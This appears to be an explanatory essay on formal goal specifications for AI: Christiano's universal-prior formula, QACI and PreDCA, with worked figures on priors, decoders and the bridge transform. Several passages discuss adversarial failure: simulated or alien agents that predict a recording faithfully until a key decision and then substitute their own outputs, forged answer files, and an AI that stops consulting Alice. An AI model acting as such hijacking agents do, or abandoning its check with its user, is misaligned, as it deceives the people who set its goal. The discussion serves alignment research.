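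The locator described so far only finds Alice's answers. To predict how she would answer a new question, the program also needs a rule for changing the simulated world, such as replacing whatever is on her screen with the new question. During the recording this rule changes nothing, because the question the formula supplies is already on the screen. A shorter program without the rule therefore predicts the recording equally well. If the rule takes 5,000 bits, the program that ignores its inputs gets 2^5000 times the weight. When the formula then supplies a question about the future of humanity, that program outputs whatever Alice actually typed the day after the experiment ended, such as an email to her sister.

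A designer could prevent this by letting a quantum random device choose between two questions with different answers. A program that ignores its inputs must guess which question came up, and loses one bit each time. After more than 5,000 choices, the program that reads its inputs has the lower score. An ordinary pseudorandom generator would not work, because the simulation of the universe would include the generator.

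### Charging for computing time

The universal prior puts no limit on how long a program runs, which is what makes simulating the whole universe competitive. There are several ways to change that. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

cost(p) = ℓ(p) + log₂(running time of p)

Under this rule, doubling a program's running time carries the same penalty as adding one bit to its length. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior is a prior over observations with a similar penalty.

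The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹²⁰ is 399, so Levin's rule adds about 400 bits to the effective length of a program that simulates the whole universe. A brain model that needs 10¹⁵ operations per second and covers a year of recording gets a penalty of about 75 bits, which gives it an advantage of 324 bits over the physics simulation. In the example above, this moves the point where the two programs tie from ten million observations to 10.3 million, so a penalty of this size matters only between programs that were nearly tied.

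The 400-bit figure is for a machine that can carry out the universe's quantum operations directly. The known general methods for simulating quantum systems exactly on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. Lloyd estimates that the universe's matter and radiation hold about 10⁹⁰ bits of information, so an exact simulation on an ordinary machine might take something like 2^(10⁹⁰) steps. Levin's penalty for that running time is 10⁹⁰ bits, more than any recording could offset. Exact physics therefore has a small penalty if the reference machine is a quantum computer, but is ruled out if it is a Turing machine. A program could save most of this time by choosing the outcomes of quantum events at random as it runs and following a single history, but it would then only approximate the physics.

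A hard time limit has a simpler effect. If the formula ignores every program that takes more than, say, 10⁵⁰ steps, it excludes simulations of the universe, however much data there is. The limit would still allow a simulation of every atom in Alice's brain for a year, which takes about 4 × 10⁴⁸ steps if each atom needs one step per femtosecond. But that program would also have to describe the initial state of around 10²⁶ atoms, which would make it so long that a much coarser program would get the lowest score.

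A hard time limit makes the hypothesis class misspecified by design, so the designer loses the guarantees that come with realizability. In return, the designer gets a simplified model of Alice instead of a model of a whole universe. Choosing the time limit partly means choosing which simplifications are acceptable, since a longer limit allows more detailed models.

### Where the recording stops

The score measures how well a program predicts the recording, but the formula uses the program to model the person's deliberation. If the recording lasts a month and the deliberation a thousand years, the score covers almost none of what the person model does. If two programs agree on every recorded answer, the choice between them depends only on their lengths.

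Even ordinary simplifications can make the person model wrong. Suppose that Alice's curiosity fades over many years, and that describing how takes 500 bits. The effect is nearly invisible in a month-long recording, so a model that omits it needs only 20 more bits to encode the recording. The simplified model then has 2^480 times the weight of the accurate one, but it is wrong about the centuries the formula simulates, because its Alice never loses her curiosity. Keeping each run of the person model short could limit this error. For example, the formula could restart Alice every morning in the state she was in when the recording began, with notes from her earlier runs. No run would last longer than the recording, but the notes would soon cover things she never thought about while being recorded.

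Small errors can also add up. Pinsker's inequality, from information theory, limits how far apart two probability distributions can be, given the extra loss from using one in place of the other. Suppose a model's loss is 0.001 bits per observation higher than that of the true distribution, and that this stays true during the deliberation. After T observations, the model's probability for any event can differ from the true probability by at most √(0.00035 · T). For a hundred observations that is 19 percentage points. At about 2,900 observations the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the error. So even if the model passed every test over ten million observations, the bound would guarantee something about its accuracy for only the first few thousand steps of the deliberation.

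The model could still reach the right conclusion without the guarantee. The real Alice wouldn't type the same thing twice either, and she might reach the same view by many different routes. Pinsker's inequality concerns every detail of the transcript, but the goal depends only on her final conclusion.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano answers the worry that minds are too fragile to specify in this way. He agrees that a slightly wrong simulation of a person will start to make bad predictions, but he thinks this makes a person easier to specify precisely, because observing the person quickly rules out models whose mistakes have visible effects. This is a good argument about broken models, such as one with a scrambled memory, which will show errors within minutes. It doesn't help with the model in which Alice never gets bored, because that mistake has no visible effect for years.

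In the same answer, Christiano says one shouldn't specify values through a definition of a human mind at all. He says a rough description is good enough to define a goal like "do whatever it is that people want" and to recommend actions like asking people when the time comes, and he considers these targets much less fragile. An AI guided by a rough model of Alice would still check with the real Alice, as long as the model correctly treats its own judgment as not final.

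*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay, objects that simplifying assumptions about a brain become assumptions about ethics. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but being able to go hungry may be part of what makes people sympathize with others. The author expects that the conclusions of centuries of simulated reflection could depend strongly on every such decision. In Christiano's formula, no one makes these decisions explicitly. The model includes hunger if doing so saves more bits than hunger takes to describe, and it may not save any if Alice had regular meals throughout the recording. A designer who wants the model to include hunger has to record Alice when she is hungry.

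The essay also considers how this worry might be unfounded. The right goal might be so clear that almost anyone who thinks for long enough will find it. A simplified Alice would then do as well as the real one, and even the choice of Alice would hardly matter. The author calls this possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. Nobody has run an experiment that resembles a thousand years of reflection, so there is no direct evidence on either side. However, people with similar starting points have reached very different moral views within one lifetime, which makes such convergence less plausible.

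Another possibility is that the lowest-scoring program contains intelligent agents who control its output, an argument that Xu's essay credits to Christiano. Very simple rules can produce a world with life in it, and Xu guesses that a program with such a world, a starting pattern and a rule for reading out bits might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes. Its inhabitants could work out that programs like theirs influence predictions elsewhere and take control of the bits that the program reads out. They could then predict someone's recording correctly until an important decision depends on it, and after that output whatever suits them. The agents can concentrate on recordings that matter, whereas a program that only simulates physics has to single out its recording from everything else in the universe. Xu's rough guesses put this advantage at a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits. A recording that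 sets the goal of a powerful AI would be an obvious target. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses a similar case, predicting what a person in a sealed room will say after a year of thought. It doubts that a speed prior would help, because a short, fast program could reason about what aliens would do without simulating them, although a commenter there didn't see how the program would know which bits to output. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so simulated agents cannot literally use it. A reply to that post answers that there are nearly always less efficient and more efficient ways to solve the same problem. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written by a former critic, now gives the argument some credence but has many reservations. The bit counts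 on both sides are guesses, so the argument doesn't establish that a program controlled by such agents would score lowest. It does mean that a good fit to the recording is weak evidence that the program is a model of Alice.

### Estimating a result that nobody can compute

No computer can evaluate the formula, so the AI would have to act on estimates. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰), which is easy to define but impossible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number to about one part in 10³⁰, because the prime number theorem gives the approximate density of primes among large numbers. No such theorem exists for what Alice would conclude, so the AI would have to base its estimates on what it knows about people.

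Participants in the 2012 discussion disagreed about whether that would be enough. One pointed out that an AI told to follow whatever program X would output, given enough time, doesn't have to run X, only to reason about its likely output, so even an AI that starts on weak hardware could be given this goal. Another agreed in principle but thought the AI might in practice need to run the program, and might use up the universe to get the computing power. A defender of the idea hoped that an AI as smart as people could reason about the outcome of the process as people do, perhaps by realizing that it can watch them or ask them. He added that this assumes the process works for the reasons its designers believe it does. He also worried that an AI that treats its surroundings as a random draw from the universal distribution might conclude that it lives in a simulation, and that the simulator's motives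 matter more than Alice's. Asking the real Alice is useful only if the program that the formula picks out resembles her. If that program is a table that answers "yes" to everything new, a good enough reasoner will discover this and stop asking her.

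## QACI: finding data on a computer inside every possible physics

Christiano's formula copies data about Alice into the goal and uses a prior to choose the program that stands for her. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) instead refers to Alice within whatever world she lives in. Leake and Persson published the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* in 2023, when both worked at Orthogonal, a non-profit research organization. Leake also explains the plan in a companion piece written as a dialogue.

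In QACI, a program saves a long file of random bits, called the question, on Alice's computer, and she opens it. If the file is noise, as it will be in our world, she has nothing to answer. If it contains an actual question, she thinks about it for about a week and saves her answer in a second file. QACI's formula defines what Alice would say to a question by replacing the noise with that question in a mathematical description of the world and reading the second file. Her answer can be a mathematical expression that depends on her answers to further questions, so she can pass notes to herself through as many simulated weeks as she needs. At the end she returns a function that scores the AI's possible actions, and the AI looks for the action with the highest score.

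The formula refers only to the files, not to Alice. It takes its goal from whoever writes the second file, so if a colleague uses her computer that week, the goal depends on the colleague. The formula also needs no separate model of the person fitted to data, because the simulated world contains the person. The method therefore depends on which worlds the formula includes and how it locates the files in them. Leake and Persson call a file used as a landmark in this way a blob.

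### Finding two bits in the Game of Life

Leake's dialogue introduces the search with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, so it can store a bit. The grid below has room for one block in columns 2–3 and another in columns 6–7. Only the first is present, so the blob is 10. The three cells on the right are a "blinker", which alternates between horizontal and vertical.

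```
. . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. # # . . . . . . . . . . .
. # # . . . . . . . # # # .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

The formula tries every pair of programs f and g. Program f takes a grid and returns a blob and a remainder, τ (tau), which records everything else. A good f here returns 1 for a full square and 0 for an empty one, and lists the other live cells in τ. It turns this grid into the blob 10 and a τ that contains the three cells of the blinker. Program g takes a blob and a τ and returns a grid. Given the blob 01 and the same τ, it builds a grid with a block in columns 6–7, none in columns 2–3, and the same blinker.

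A pair counts only if, for every possible blob b″, f turns g(b″, τ) back into b″ and τ. This rules out an f that always outputs 10, because it would still output 10 after g had written 01.

Many bad decoders pass the test. For example, f can read one cell as the first bit and another as the second. The grid has 7 live cells and 63 dead ones, so 441 ordered pairs of cells read 10. Some of those pairs include a cell of the blinker, so writing a new blob there would wreck the blinker. Accidental matches like these disappear if the blob has a billion random bits. But an f that reads any billion cells and flips the wrong bits, using a stored list, also passes. Such a decoder could read a file out of a brick wall. Its list is as long as the blob, so the formula can suppress it by giving long programs very little weight.

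### How the formula weighs a match

If f finds the blob in world-state ω, the match gets the weight

simplicity(f, g) · δ(ω) · average over b′ of [ sharedpast(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (time(g) + time(f)) ]

where b′ runs over all blobs of the same length.

The formula measures simplicity with a version of the universal prior over pairs of programs, so anything f and g have in common adds to their complexity only once. All the searches in the formula can also share a string ξ, which might describe how to read a laptop's memory from the positions of particles. Each search then needs to add only the date and the memory range.

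The factor δ(ω) measures how prominent the world-state is in the history of its universe, and it falls as 1/(n+1)², where n is the step number. In the grid, f finds the blob again at every step, because the block never changes. For each f, the formula keeps only the world-state with the highest δ, which in a single history is the earliest. Leake intends this to stop a later AI from capturing the pointer by filling the universe with copies of the file.

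Dividing by running time penalizes slow decoders. The size of the remainder isn't penalized directly, but f has to produce it. If f has to copy out the rest of a universe that holds 10⁹⁰ bits, it needs at least 10⁹⁰ steps, and the weight drops by at least that factor.

The last factor should be high when the world with the new blob could have come from nearly the same past. This causes a problem in the Game of Life, where each starting grid leads to only one history. If that history produced 10, the same grid with 01 never occurs, so it shares no past with the original and the factor is zero. The published formula also gives a world-state that never occurs an empty future, so a new question would get no answer. QACI therefore needs a world in which chance could have produced any question. Quantum mechanics provides one, on the many-worlds view that the formula follows, if a quantum device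 produced the noise. Every possible question then has a branch of history in which the device wrote it, and replacing the file means moving to that branch.

In the published formula, Leake and Persson measure how far ω₂ lies in the future of ω₁ by multiplying the probability that the machine reaches ω₁ at some step by the probability that it reaches ω₂ at a later step. This product can be high even if the two lie on different branches, so it measures order in time rather than descent. The natural fix is to restart the machine from ω₁ and see what follows. Leake says in the dialogue's closing list of open problems that she isn't strongly confident in how this part of the formula is put together.

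### What a bit of physics costs

The QACI formula uses a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any quantum algorithm, in place of laws of nature. A world-state is one configuration of this machine, consisting of its tape, internal state and head position. A universe is whatever follows from a particular starting tape. If a quantum computer can run our physics, at least one starting tape makes the machine do so.

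To weigh the tapes, Leake and Persson read each one as a binary number N, in which a 1 in cell n contributes 2ⁿ, and give it a weight proportional to

1 / (N + 1)²

If the last 1 is in cell L−1, the program is L bits long, N lies between 2^(L−1) and 2^L − 1, and the weight lies between 4^−L and 4^−(L−1). Each extra bit in the program roughly doubles N, which divides the weight by about four. For example, the weight is about one in a million for N = 1,000 and about one in four million for N = 2,000.

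The universal prior described earlier only halves a program's weight for each extra bit. The two rules are still similar, because there are 2^(L−1) tapes of length L and their combined weight also halves with each extra bit. The factor of four comes from the exponent 2, and an exponent of 1.5 would give 2.8. In the dialogue, Shinji, a boy who raises many of the objections, asks why the exponent is 2. Ritsuko, the scientist who presents the plan, answers that you have to pick something at some point and 2 is a natural choice. Leake wrote in a forum comment that weighting positions by one over their square seems much simpler to her than using the universal prior a second time.

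Decoders get the same complexity penalty as the laws of physics. Under the simplicity measure Leake and Persson suggest, a pair of programs that i bits can generate in n steps gets weight 1/(2^i · (n+1))², so each extra bit again divides the weight by four. Moving a bit of complexity from the laws of physics to the decoder therefore leaves the combined weight unchanged. If our world is data inside some giant computer, as in AIXI-atomic's false universe, a suitable f can still read the file, but it needs more bits and more steps, which lower its weight.

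The machine has to be quantum because the time weights, like Levin's penalty on running time, penalize long computations. On a quantum machine, the 10¹²⁰ or so steps of our universe lower its weight about as much as 400 extra bits of start tape would. On an ordinary machine, the penalty might be equivalent to 10⁹⁰ bits. Ritsuko says it would be strange for a universe like ours to be penalized that heavily, but that it might be unless ordinary computers with random bits can do efficiently everything quantum computers can, which most computer scientists doubt. She also rejects time weights that halve at every step, because they would make our world exponentially unlikely on any machine.

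One reader replied under the dialogue that simulating the universe looks very hard for a quantum computer too. In 2012, Stephen Jordan, Keith Lee and John Preskill published an efficient quantum algorithm for simulating particle collisions in a simple field theory, but nobody has one for the whole Standard Model. One reason is that the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and physicists have no agreed way to put such a theory on a grid. Nobody knows the right quantum theory of gravity either.

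The quantum machine also changes how fast weight falls as the description of physics gets longer. A short start tape can make the machine toss L quantum coins, treat the results as a program and run it. Every program of length L then runs in some branch with weight 2^−L, up to a constant factor for the short tape. For long programs this is far more than 4^−L, so in the whole sum each extra bit of physics reduces the weight by a factor of about two rather than four.

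The file has to be readable on the machine's tape, and correct physical laws don't guarantee that. Program f reads one configuration of the tape at a time, never the whole quantum state. A simulation of our physics whose starting tape recorded particles' momenta instead of their positions could be perfectly accurate, but no single configuration would contain a legible file.

### Real numbers and rounding

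Physicists state their theories with real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. Shinji asks how a discrete machine can compute such a universe. Ritsuko proposes running it for one step with every number cut to one binary digit, then again from the start for two steps with two digits, and so on. She argues that for any event a finite time after the beginning, from some run onwards, nobody could tell the computed version from the one with real numbers.

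Chaos is a clear problem for this argument because it makes small rounding errors grow. One of the simplest chaotic rules takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and keeps only the fractional part. Starting from 1/3, the exact sequence alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, but any error in the starting value doubles at each step.

| Binary digits kept | Value at step 3 (true value 0.6667) | Value at step 10 (true value 0.3333) |
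|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5000 | 0.0000 |
| 10 | 0.6641 | 0.0000 |
| 20 | 0.6667 | 0.3330 |

Under Ritsuko's scheme, the last step of every run comes out as zero because the run has no digits left. But step 3 is nearly right from the tenth run on, and step 10 from the twentieth. So her claim holds for any fixed time, though simulating a longer time takes more digits, here one more per step.

In the real world the numbers are larger but still finite. A molecule in air collides about seven billion times a second. Each collision magnifies an error in its path a few hundred times, using up about eight binary digits of precision, so following classical molecules for the age of the universe would take around 2 × 10²⁸ digits. Rounding harms a quantum state much less, because each step preserves the distance between two states, so errors add up instead of multiplying. To keep the total error over 10¹²⁰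 steps below a thousandth, each step needs an accuracy of 10^−123, or about 409 binary digits. If one step is a Planck time, the first of Ritsuko's runs to reach the present day has about 8 × 10⁶⁰ digits, more than enough in either case. Cutting space into a grid is a separate approximation, and its error depends on physics at scales nobody has probed.

Shinji objects that the people in such a computation are only approximations of us. Ritsuko replies that he could be the approximation himself and be unable to tell, and that real numbers aren't needed to explain anything we observe. This is a reasonable answer about which people are real, but the pointer depends on the narrower question of whether the approximate Alice gives each possible answer with about the same probability as the real one. The figures above suggest that she does despite rounding errors, but they don't cover a start tape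 whose laws are wrong.

### How closely the worlds must match ours

Leake leaves open how precisely the prior must capture our world for the formula to find the right files, a problem she calls "physics embedding". She has asked whether searching a single program that runs everything would be enough, and whether the formula should require a world to contain something like a copy of Wikipedia before counting it as ours.

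The formula does not require the true laws of physics. A universe with a slightly different electron mass also has branches that contain the right files, and it gets weight in proportion to how probable those branches are. An action's final score is an average over all such worlds. So the pointer can still work when many of the hypotheses are wrong, as long as most of the weight is on worlds where Alice answers as the real Alice would.

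Random files are poor evidence that a world is ours. Suppose a quantum device writes a billion random bits. Under the true physics, the branch with exactly those bits has a probability of at most 2^−1,000,000,000. A short start tape that only tosses a billion quantum coins and writes down the results also has a branch with exactly those bits, with the same probability. But it has shorter laws, a much smaller world and a simpler decoder, so it outweighs our world. A longer file doesn't help, because both probabilities fall together.

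Leake and Persson require a world to contain two further blobs, one saved before the question and one saved after it but before anyone launches the AI. They suggest filling these with a dump of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, the AI's code, a copy of a language model and an explanation of QACI itself. This helps because our physics is much more likely than a series of coin tosses to produce an encyclopedia about the Earth.

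A stronger rival than plain coin tosses is a start tape containing a text generator that turns coin tosses into plausible encyclopedia articles. The best compression programs shrink a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to a little over a hundred megabytes, or roughly 900 million bits, which suggests that a good generator would produce the exact text with a probability of very roughly 2^−900,000,000. For our world to win, the true physics, starting from the beginning of the universe, has to produce that text with a higher probability. Specifying the laws, the location of the Earth and the running time might take thousands of bits, which hardly matters on this scale. Most of the bits go to chance events, such as which species evolved, which people were born and which words an editor chose. Nobody has estimated how many bits of chance went into Wikipedia. The brain model in Christiano's formula likewise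 wins only if it predicts the recorded data better than a compact fake does.

Leake distinguishes two ways of finding the wrong files. One is a "naive" mislocation, in which the formula locates something meaningless, like the coin-tossing world or a stray pair of cells in the grid. She hopes these do little harm, because the scores they produce are noise and the scores from the real Alice should stand out in the average. Whether they do depends on the weights. The formula rescales the answers for each location of the question so that they sum to one, so a coin-tossing world isn't penalized for rarely containing a valid answer. If such worlds outweigh ours by 2^1000, their noise has to cancel to better than one part in 2^1000 for Alice's opinion to matter. Random mathematics is unlikely to cancel that precisely, since short formulas turn up more often than long ones, and a short formula such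 as "the first bit of the action" favors some actions over others.

She worries more about the "adversarial" kind, in which some agent, such as an alien superintelligence or an unaligned AI on Earth, plants files so that the formula finds the agent's answers instead of Alice's. Christiano's formula faces the same problem of simulated agents. Besides preferring early matches, Leake and Persson require each answer to begin with a long signature, computed from the answer and the question by a function that the AI lacks the computing power to evaluate. They also want the signature to take longer to compute than a correct f and g could run. If a correct f has to copy out a universe of 10⁹⁰ bits, nobody on Earth could meet that condition, because the signature would take too long to compute. Leake would like someone with a better grasp of physics to work out whether many-worlds quantum mechanics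 lets aliens forge any possible blob. The coin-tossing example suggests that it does for random bits, though the forgery would have a tiny branch weight, as our own random file does.

### If no start tape runs our physics, or only a long one does

Misato, the third main character in the dialogue, suggests giving the machine a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer can settle. Ritsuko agrees that this is possible and explains how to divide weight among the infinitely many operations in each oracle call. She leaves the oracle out because ordinary computation already explains what we observe. When Misato asks whether she could repair the mathematics if the whole picture were wrong, Ritsuko says it would depend on how it was wrong.

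The coin-tossing argument gives a partial answer. Suppose that some process in nature emitted the digits of an uncomputable sequence. No program could predict them all, but a tape that tosses a coin for each digit has a branch that matches every digit so far, and the weight of that branch halves with each digit. If a million such digits had affected the history of the Earth, our world would incur a penalty of a million bits, which is small compared with the 900 million bits of the fake encyclopedia. During Alice's simulated week, new coin tosses would replace the true digits, which matters only if her answer depends on them. If uncomputable processes affected every atom all the time, the penalty would grow until the fakes outweighed the real encyclopedia. The formula would still have a definite value, but it would be unrelated to Alice, as in the row of cells with the wrong rule.

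Coin tosses can also fill in a complicated starting state, again halving the weight for each bit that influenced the landmarks. Each bit in the description of the laws reduces the weight by about the same factor, so even a million bits of laws would be tolerable in this comparison. An inefficient simulation reduces the weight more. If simulating our physics takes exponentially many steps even on a quantum machine, the time weights penalize it as they would on an ordinary machine, and almost any fake has more weight.

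### Objections to starting from the beginning

The LessWrong post *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that goals like QACI are useless to any agent that has to fit inside the universe. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) According to the post, small errors grow so fast that no intelligence, however large, could reproduce our history by simulating the universe from the start. The post recommends rewriting such formulas to work on a patch of spacetime with conditions set at its edges.

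In the first of two replies in the comments, Leake argued that the part of the universe that could have influenced us is much smaller than the part we could influence, so a large enough quantum computer might one day simulate our whole past. The hard part would be finding the right starting state, which might take exponential time. The critic still disagreed, saying that no computer will ever determine to five decimal places the air temperature at a given spot over the ocean at the moment an apple hit Newton's head. Even with a large enough computer, a quantum simulation from the right starting state would contain every branch, and someone would still have to find the one with our Newton in it.

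Leake's second reply was that the AI can reason about the simulation's result without running it, an argument that readers of Christiano's proposal had also made. By analogy, she doesn't know what her neighbour was thinking yesterday at noon, but she can say that he was more likely thinking about his own family than about hers. This convinced the critic that QACI does not fail in the way the post had claimed.

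The computation that exact physics would require is therefore no objection to the AI's side of the plan. Whether the formula's value depends on Alice is a separate question, and the weights determine the answer. If most of the weight lies on coin-tossing worlds or alien forgeries, the AI would learn little about the goal from good guesses about her opinions. Another reader of the dialogue thought the scheme would work only with a strongly superintelligent AI, and preferred a plan that starts to help at lower levels of ability.

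The 2023 posts appear to be the latest full public version of the formula. Leake's forum profile still lists her as Orthogonal's co-founder and head of research, and *Orthogonal*, the statement that announced the organization, called unlisted posts a reasonable default for its research, so there may be later work that outsiders haven't seen. In a later post, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake calls the malignancy of the prior a strong crux for designing an AI's goal. The usual sources of hypotheses, she writes, are Solomonoff induction, versions of it that penalize running time, and the implicit preferences of neural networks. The concern is about which hypotheses carry the most weight, so it would remain even if someone proved that a quantum Turing machine can compute our physics exactly.

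## PreDCA and infra-Bayesian physicalism: asking which computations the world runs

QACI refers to Alice through a file, so its formula needs a decoder that can read the file in every possible physics. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), treats Alice herself as a program. A formula can then refer to her in any world that runs this program, whether the world consists of particles, fields or something nobody has thought of. The AI looks for programs that could have prevented it from existing, works out which of them is its user, and adopts that program's goal.

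This requires defining what it means for a world to run a program. Kosoy and Alexander Appel based their definition on infra-Bayesianism, their theory of how to make decisions when the hypothesis class may not contain the true world.

### Choosing by the worst case

The podcast AXRP (2021) presented infra-Bayesianism as an answer to two problems. An agent may be unable to consider the exact form of its environment, and the environment may be able to simulate what the agent will do. The mathematics wiki nLab's entry *infra-Bayesianism* connects the theory to imprecise probability, where a belief can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

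The earlier learner has only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time, but the real coin is fair. Suppose the learner can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline before each toss. A correct bet wins $10 and a wrong one loses $11, so every bet on the fair coin loses 50 cents on average. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weights declines only when it has seen as many heads as tails. A single extra head raises its probability of heads to 58%, and a bet on heads looks profitable at anything above 52.4%. Ties become rarer as the tosses go on, so it ends up betting nearly every time.

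An infra-Bayesian agent can combine the two distributions into one hypothesis, a set that contains both of them and every mixture. For each toss, the probability of heads can then be anything from 30% to 70%. The agent has no opinion about which member of the set is correct, and it values each action by the member under which that action does worst:

value(a) = min over p in the set of the expected payoff of a under p

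A bet on heads does worst when the chance of heads is 30%, losing $4.70 on average. A bet on tails does equally badly when that chance is 70%, and declining always gives zero, so the agent declines. The fair coin is in the set even though nobody listed it, so the agent's average payoff can't fall below the worst-case value it calculated.

This caution also makes the agent refuse some favorable bets. On a fair coin, a bet that wins $10 or loses $9 earns 50 cents on average, but the agent refuses it because the worst case is an average loss of $3.30. The guarantee also fails if the real coin lands heads 80% of the time, because the true world still has to be in the set. But a set can be much easier to get right than a single distribution. For example, a hypothesis can fix every even-numbered toss as heads and leave the odd-numbered ones completely open. In the same way, a physical theory that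 leaves quantum gravity open could be a true hypothesis.

### When a world runs a program

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start from a problem with agents like AIXI. Physics has no privileged observer, so such an agent needs a bridge rule that connects the state of the universe to its own camera and motors. They expect the bridge rule to take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. They also point out that such an agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust as that it is a robot.

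An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent has joint beliefs about physics and mathematics. Each hypothesis has its own set Φ of physical states, which might be arrangements of atoms in one hypothesis and of quantum fields in another. All hypotheses share a set Γ, whose members each assign an output to every program on a fixed list. Only one member of Γ is correct, but the agent doesn't know which because it can't run every program. A hypothesis Θ is a set of probability distributions over pairs of a member of Γ and a member of Φ.

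Roughly, a world runs a program if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different. For example, a program P could output 0 or 1, and a world could have one lamp that is off or on.

| How the lamp depends on P | Pairs the hypothesis allows | Does this world run P? |
|---|---|---|
| It copies P's output | (0, off) and (1, on) | Yes |
| It is always off | (0, off) and (1, off) | Not necessarily |
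| It is on 20% of the time if P outputs 0, and 90% if P outputs 1 | All four | With probability at least 70% |

Kosoy and Appel call the rule that gives these answers the bridge transform. It attaches to each pair a set α of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If α is {1}, the world contains the fact that P outputs 1, so P is running. If α is {0, 1}, nothing in the world depends on P. A candidate α passes if the hypothesis still allows the pair when the output is replaced by any other member of α and the lamp stays the same. When the lamp copies P and is on, α = {0, 1} fails, because changing the output from 1 to 0 gives (0, on), which the hypothesis excludes. The same α passes when the lamp is always off.

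For the noisy lamp, the two distributions overlap by 20% on "on" and 10% on "off", so the lamp behaves as if it copied P 70% of the time and was independent of P the other 30%. The 70% is the total variation distance between the distributions, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A theorem in the post shows that the highest probability the transform allows for P not running is one minus this distance, or 30% here.

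The transform gives only a lower bound. In the world where the lamp is always off, α = {0} also passes the test when P outputs 0, because a detail the hypothesis omits might depend on P.

The construction doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 excludes every world in which the sum comes out differently, so by this test the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. Kosoy told a reader that asking whether the world runs a program only makes sense if the agent has Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty without probabilities, about the program's output.

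Uncertainty about the physics can also make the transform miss a program that is running. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the lamp copies P's output or reverses it. P runs either way, but if the agent first merges the two cases into a single fifty-fifty hypothesis, the lamp is on with probability one half whatever P outputs, and the transform no longer finds P. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then average the results.

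### Coarse models in this framework

Suppose a room has two lamps, and P's output determines which one is lit. If a model records only the number of lit lamps, that number is always one, so the transform can't detect P. If the model records each lamp separately, the transform detects P. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, moving to a more detailed description can reveal further running programs but never removes one. If the extra detail depends on the programs only through the state in the less detailed description, both descriptions give exactly the same running programs.

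For a pointer to Alice, this means that a model containing only her typed words could establish that the world runs her program, and a later theory of what keyboards are made of would not overturn that conclusion. However, the theorem only compares descriptions that agree with each other and differ in detail, so it gives no guarantee for a coarse model that is wrong, such as one that connects Alice's program to the words her neighbour typed.

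Kosoy and Appel use the same idea to address ontological crises. They define an agent's losses over which programs run and what they output, because these mean the same thing under every physical theory. They considered translating each theory's states into a fixed vocabulary of valuable things, but the translation would be another bridge rule.

To define a diamond maximizer, for example, the designer picks any theory in which "diamond" has a clear meaning and writes a program that simulates it. The world then contains a diamond if it runs the part of the simulation that contains one. In AIXI-atomic's false universe, this definition would still count the diamonds on Earth, because the giant computer runs those computations. It would also count a diamond in any other simulation that is detailed enough, so the agent might fill the universe with computers instead of physical diamonds. Kosoy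 and Appel say there is no single right theory to start from. The choice is part of the definition, and it settles cases like carbon-14.

### PreDCA's three steps

The AI begins with precursor detection. A program H is a precursor of the AI if H could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently. The engineer who pressed the start button qualifies. Her cat might also qualify because it could have chewed through the power cable, as might distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago.

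In the classification step, the AI selects its user from these candidates. It could favour candidates with a very short causal path to it, such as someone in the same room. It could also use a rough model of human thinking from cognitive science to rule out cats and aliens.

Finally, the AI infers the user's utility function from their behaviour and maximizes it. It considers only the user as they were before the AI existed, so it can't make its job easier by changing what the user wants. If there are several users, it combines their utility functions.

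All three steps depend on a measure of how well a program pursues a goal. In terms of utilities, it is

g(H | U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(⌜H⌝, π) ≥ U(⌜H⌝, H*) ], with π drawn from ξ

Here H is the program that might be Alice and ⌜H⌝ is its source code, which identifies the program in the world. A policy assigns an action to every possible history of observations, and H* is the policy that H actually follows. ξ is a probability distribution over policies, and π is a policy drawn from it. U(⌜H⌝, π) is the expected utility if H behaved according to π. If only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as Alice's, g is 10 bits. The weight of a candidate utility function is then

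weight(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[ U(⌜H⌝, π) ≥ U(⌜H⌝, H*) ] = 2^(g(H | U) − K(U))

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A goal scores well if it is simple and few policies would serve it better than Alice's does. The AI compares programs by the same quantity, g(H | U) − K(U). Infinitely many programs would produce the behaviour it has observed, and it takes the most agent-like one as the person.

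The direction of the inequality has caused confusion. Kosoy and Appel write their measure with losses, so "at least as good" means ≤. An early summary of PreDCA kept the ≤ but switched to utilities, which would give the most competent agents a score near zero. A reader pointed this out, and the summary's writer reversed the inequality after checking with Kosoy.

### Does the formula recover what Alice wants?

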